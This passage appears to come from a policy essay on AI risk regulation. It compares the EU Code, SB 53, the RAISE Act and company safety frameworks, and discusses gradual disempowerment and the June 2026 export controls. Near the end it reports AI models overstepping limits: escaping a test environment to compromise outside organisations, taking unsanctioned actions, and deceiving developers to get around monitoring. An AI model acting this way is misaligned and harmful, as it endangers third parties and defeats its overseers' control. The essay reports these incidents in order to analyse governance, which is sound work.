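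That seems right about where the process would probably end, but the route still matters, because a government that guarded only against coups could miss a concentration of power that nobody had planned. The notes accept this point. They also question whether handing decisions to AI is always bad, since a well-aligned system might serve people better than selfish or incompetent officials do.

A gradual problem also leaves time to respond, and ordinary politics offers remedies for each part of the loop. A government can tax capital, limit lobbying, enforce competition law and require that humans, not AI systems, command the police. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some similar measures but expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule prevents companies from making, the harder they will try to get around it. A country that gives up too much growth may also lose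 influence to one that doesn't.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could increase inequality, weaken the free press and help authoritarian governments. They think that if AI is a normal technology, such harms matter far more than the catastrophes that dominate the debate. They say their position roughly matches Kasirzadeh's focus on accumulative risk, except that her account relies more on attackers and they think the harms are unlikely to be existential. Whether or not the harms are existential, a government has good reason to protect elections and its tax base. The disagreement matters more when a remedy requires large sacrifices, because preventing extinction would justify much greater sacrifices than preventing a rise in inequality.

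### What evidence would show compounding?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step towards catastrophe needs its own evidence. Proof that AI has taken over many decisions wouldn't show that people had lost meaningful influence, let alone that they could never regain it. They also say that risks can interact without sharing causes or needing the same safeguards.

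Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. They would also track AI's part in lobbying, which turns economic power into political power. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a clear formal definition, even within military AI. Without one, almost any social trend could seem like evidence of gradual disempowerment.

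To show that harms compound, researchers would need to find that one makes another worse. Two harms may grow together because they share a cause or by coincidence. For the tax loop, researchers could compare similar regions where AI had reduced payroll tax revenue by different amounts, and see whether the governments that lost more later spent less on education or became less responsive to voters. If neither happened, the link between revenue and influence would look weak. Finding out will take years, since researchers still disagree about whether AI has reduced junior hiring.

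Expert surveys don't settle the matter either. In a survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more, but the categories overlap. An AI-designed biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk, so combining the figures would count some harms twice.

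Researchers could test a smaller feedback loop sooner. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models people who delegate work to AI, lose skill and then delegate more. Past a threshold, the decline continues by itself. The threshold comes from the model's equations, but the paper proposes randomised trials that would vary people's access to AI and measure their skills over time. A positive result would show that one kind of dependence reinforces itself, though not that governments would stop serving citizens. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, likewise distinguishes individual disempowerment from the more permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

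### One regulator or several?

If harms do compound, someone has to look at them together, but one body need not be responsible for all of them. A single AI regulator would need experts on banking, elections, labour markets and computer security, and it would probably know less about each than existing agencies do. It could also become so busy with urgent incidents that it neglected the slow changes it was meant to notice.

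Kasirzadeh's network of monitors avoids some of this. The US Congress tried something similar after the 2008 financial crisis when it created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings existing regulators together to look for threats to the whole financial system. The council didn't prevent the bank failures of 2023, so sharing information doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

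Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if AI improves only gradually. This weakens the case for slowing AI development, because a slowdown might only delay the same outcome unless governments used the time to change how they raise money, protect elections and control their security forces. Governments could start some of that work now.

A coordinating body could begin with the narrower task of checking how each proposed remedy would affect other harms. Before a government introduced a tax on AI, for example, the body could ask whether people would own the money it raised or whether a minister could withdraw it.

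## Laws and company frameworks that list risks one by one

Most recent laws on frontier AI treat AI risk partly as several risks and partly as one problem. They name a few risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, but require developers to take many of the same steps for all of them. Developers must write a safety framework, assess their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

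*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper by the American think tank CSIS, compares nine bills, codes and voluntary commitments dating up to June 2026. It concludes that they largely agree on how a developer should manage a model's risks but disagree about which risks to cover, how large a model must be before the rules apply, and how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

### Four lists

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way of meeting them. Independent experts drafted the Code's safety chapter for the European Commission, and the Future of Life Institute reproduces it as *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of whole populations or powerful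 decision-makers.

The EU calls these "systemic risks", which under EU law must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affect the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the companies and people who use those models. The EU doesn't use the term to mean harm that arises from many people and systems interacting.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is narrower. It addresses "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

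New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definition of catastrophic risk but gives developers less time to report incidents. The testing proposal Anthropic (2026) published in June would go further than either state law by letting a government agency block or deter the release of a dangerous model.

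All four use the amount of computation in a model's training to decide whether the rules apply.

| | Risks named | Models and developers covered | Duties shared by all the risks | What differs by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | CBRN weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the EU's AI Office designates | Safety framework, report on each model, security, monitoring after release, incident reports, outside evaluation with exceptions | Scenarios, tests, danger levels and safeguards |
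| SB 53 | CBRN weapons; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | Published framework and risk assessments, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Nothing set by law; each developer chooses its thresholds |
| RAISE Act | The same three | The same | Similar, but incident reports within 72 hours | Nothing set by law |
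| Anthropic's proposal | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated AI research | Models above 10²⁵ operations from developers with AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion | Published test results, risk report every six months, outside evaluator, security, incident reports within 15 days | Tests; public defences for biology and cyber only |

The thresholds for coverage don't depend on any particular risk. Such thresholds are simple to administer, but a small model that specialised in designing pathogens could escape both state laws. The EU's AI Office can designate such a model as covered if it meets the other conditions. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above California's threshold and about 15 more above the EU's. The real numbers are probably higher, since the three didn't include Anthropic's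 Mythos or Fable. The experts who drafted the EU Code assumed that it would apply to between five and 15 companies, but worried that the EU threshold would cover too many models, and warned that hundreds might pass it within a few years.

The state laws mainly require companies to keep their own promises. Neither sets a level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back. Under New York's RAISE Act, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Anthropic wants penalties to rise with a company's global revenue.

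### Following biological weapons through the EU Code

Under the EU Code, a developer deals with the risk of biological weapons in five steps:

1. It writes scenarios, such as a beginner using the model's advice to obtain and spread a pathogen.
2. It tests what the model can do, for example by comparing beginners who have the model with beginners who don't. The testers need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible and must try as hard as a real attacker would.
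3. It compares the results with tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous capability that it has defined in advance. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
4. It adds the safeguards that its framework requires at that tier, such as refusals or access for vetted users only, and checks whether an attacker could get around them.
5. It estimates the remaining risk, leaving a margin for error, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, improve the safeguards and assess the risk again.

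The steps are the same for cyberattacks, but the tests and safeguards differ. The Code lists filtering the training data as a possible safeguard but doesn't require it for every risk, so a developer can filter out dangerous biology and leave in ordinary code.

The developer must also decide whether the overall risk is acceptable. If four independent risks each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be nearly 4%. A developer could reasonably accept each risk alone but reject the total. The Code leaves the developer to work out how to combine the risks, which is difficult when one can set off another.

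Anthropic took similar steps under its own framework in May 2025. After its planning trial with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for CBRN weapons. It released the model with filters that blocked dangerous answers about such weapons and tightened security around the model's weights. The filters dealt with one risk, but the tighter security made the model harder to steal for any purpose.

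### The companies' own lists

The leading companies had such frameworks before the laws required them, and their lists differ.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reached the "High" level needed safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" needed them during development too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and took a more exploratory approach to misalignment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, while the company kept cyberattacks under review. All three companies tied stronger security for a model's weights to at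 least some of their thresholds.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025, five months before Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. The two companies have similar products but made opposite decisions about much the same hazard. OpenAI has signed the EU Code, so it still has to assess manipulation for models it sells in Europe. A public list like the Code's can protect people when a company drops a risk too soon.

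Under SB 53, a large developer can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

### What happens to a risk that isn't on the list

A company that follows the EU Code has to look for risks beyond the four named ones. The Code suggests areas to consider, including privacy, public mental health, economic security and the environment. The company decides which of the risks it finds meet the EU definition of a systemic risk, and the Code requires nothing more for the rest. The company must assess those that meet the definition, but can use looser criteria when measurable tiers don't suit them.

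California and New York don't require this kind of search. Their definition covers only harm from a single incident, so it excludes job losses and the gradual loss of political influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, however great the total harm. It also covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without human supervision, so it seems to exclude an attack on a power grid by a model that a criminal closely supervises. The EU Code covers attacks with or without supervision.

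Lists can also go out of date quickly. When Anthropic proposed a federal transparency law in 2025, it gave CBRN weapons and misaligned models as examples of serious risks, but not cyberattacks. By June 2026, Mythos had made cyberattacks impossible to leave out. In its new proposal, Anthropic expects the list of covered risks to change again. But the agency would be able to block a model only over the four listed risks, and adding a fifth would require amending the law. The limit is still useful, because an official who could block a model for any reason could also punish a company for its politics.

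New York's new AI office will recommend changes to the law in annual reports, starting in January 2028. That is a slow way to correct the law's list of risks, given how much changed between 2025 and 2026.

Other laws can cover what these leave out. California has a separate law for companion chatbots. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a draft federal bill, released in June 2026, that would require safety audits of frontier models and make companies report when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs. The layoff rule wouldn't save jobs, but it would give researchers some of the data they lack.

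### The June export controls

In June 2026 the US government restricted two whole models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, because of a concern about their safeguards. An executive order that month had only set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to their models before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter about the two models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. The law firm calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

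The government did not publish the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic said officials were concerned about reported jailbreaks.

The order applied to foreign nationals, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly check everyone's nationality. Programmers, researchers and security teams therefore lost access, as did any criminals using the models. There is no good public estimate of how much work this prevented. The order could also have denied Anthropic's foreign safety researchers access to the models whose safeguards needed attention.

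Two weeks later the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. The government withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and access to both models returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled product will reach the wrong people. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards.

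A targeted remedy seems to have ended the dispute. The government might have got better safeguards by asking for them and setting a deadline, without taking the models from everyone. The defence of the order is that a jailbreak for a very capable model can do harm within days, and that losing its best products gave Anthropic a strong reason to hurry. Those reasons would justify a short emergency suspension, but even an emergency suspension needs published grounds and a clear test for lifting it. Under Anthropic's proposal, the agency might have to go to court and prove one of a few specific violations.

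Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that the government's approach is volatile and undercuts global efforts on AI safety. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. Companies have to guess what that system requires, while they can learn what to test from a published list.

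### How many measures are specific to one risk?

If most proposed safeguards worked against only one hazard, that would support treating AI risk as several separate risks. The best place to check this is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, a database of 2,206 measures from 47 frameworks. The researchers screened more than 12,000 records to find these frameworks, and classified each measure by the risk it addresses, among other things.

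The project's published summary doesn't give the number of measures that address a single risk, or any basis for estimating it. Even a full count from the database would probably make such measures look rarer than they are, because the researchers excluded documents about only one risk. They would leave out a guide to screening DNA orders, for instance, though everything in it is specific to biology. The count would also include proposed measures regardless of whether they work.

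Anthropic's proposal has 19 headed recommendations on developers' transparency, outside evaluation, security and basic enforcement, which apply to all four risks. Another 28 are for making society more resilient, 13 to biological threats and 15 to cyberattacks. By this rough count, about 60% of the recommendations each address a single kind of threat. One company's headings don't represent the whole field, and they vary in scope from a rule about redactions to a national programme for patching software. But they show a sensible division, in which the shared measures mostly apply to the developer and the specific ones mostly protect hospitals, laboratories and networks.

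### Do more capable models do more harm?

Rules that apply only to the largest models are based on the assumption that danger grows with capability. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), Mia Hoffmann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found only a weak relationship between the two. She drew on a detailed review of more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, then checked her categories against a random sample of 200.

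She identified six ways in which AI causes harm. Three are intentional: people design a system to do harm, misuse one that others designed for something else, or attack a system to change what it does. The other three are unintentional: the system makes an error, the people overseeing it fail to correct it, or it does harm because of where an organisation uses it. Many cases involved simple systems with one purpose. Limits on frontier models would not have prevented one such case, in which antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens so that Google's image search would show them to people who searched for a Jewish baby stroller.

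Hoffmann concludes that no single approach will prevent all these harms, and that measures aimed at models could especially neglect poor oversight and unsuitable uses. Her evidence for the variety of harms is good, but her evidence on the role of capability is weaker. The database relies on news reports, which favour striking stories, and it leaves out harms that don't occur as separate incidents. It also doesn't show how often each kind of system causes harm relative to its use. If ten out of a million businesses using simple systems harm someone, and one out of five frontier developers does, simple systems account for more incidents even though a frontier developer is far more likely to cause one.

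Her study also predates the incidents of 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. CFO Dive reports that three Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and compromised three outside organisations. Weaker models would have struggled to do this. Most of the unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's test also came from one of the most capable models.

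Hoffmann's finding therefore probably still holds for most AI harm, including harm from companion chatbots and biased software, but not for autonomous hacking. Even for hacking, the evidence links capability to dangerous behaviour more than to actual harm, because the incidents of 2026 did little lasting damage. A size threshold makes sense for rules about catastrophic cyberattacks, but not as a general test of which AI systems can hurt people.

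### Duties that serve every risk

Supporters of model-level rules can reply that some duties help with every risk, including risks that aren't on any list. Security is the clearest example. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and use it for hacking, fraud or weapons, so preventing the theft reduces all three risks. Whistleblower protection also helps with unlisted risks, as long as the law doesn't limit it to named ones, because employees can report dangers that legislators never thought of.

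Incident reporting also helps with several risks, but what companies must report depends on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. It might have qualified under another clause, about models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill drafted in July 2026, drops the injury condition. Its wording would more clearly require companies to report early warnings like the ones OpenAI missed in May and June, when a report could still have prevented the break-in.

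Outside testing is harder to share between risks, because a person who can judge a model's knowledge of viruses may know nothing about hacking. The methods are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law because its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no mature group of independent evaluators, and the EU Code lets a company skip outside evaluation if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. CSIS reports that California and New York dropped compulsory outside evaluation from the final versions of their bills, while Illinois kept it.

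A law that requires tests nobody can do well may produce reassuring reports without making AI much safer. Stout's objection to verifying whole systems is also fair if the only worry is the misuse of a few capabilities. But outside evaluators can find problems that a company has missed or would rather not mention, and a shared requirement gives them a reason to develop better tests. Governments could fund evaluators, as Anthropic suggests, so that the evaluators don't depend on the companies they judge.

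These duties mainly reduce risk at the developer, which is why Anthropic adds separate measures for biology and cybersecurity. For loss of control, it lists only research directions, such as ways to detect and shut down AI systems that have escaped. So far, laws can do little about loss of control beyond improving network security and requiring testing, monitoring and reporting at the company that built the model.
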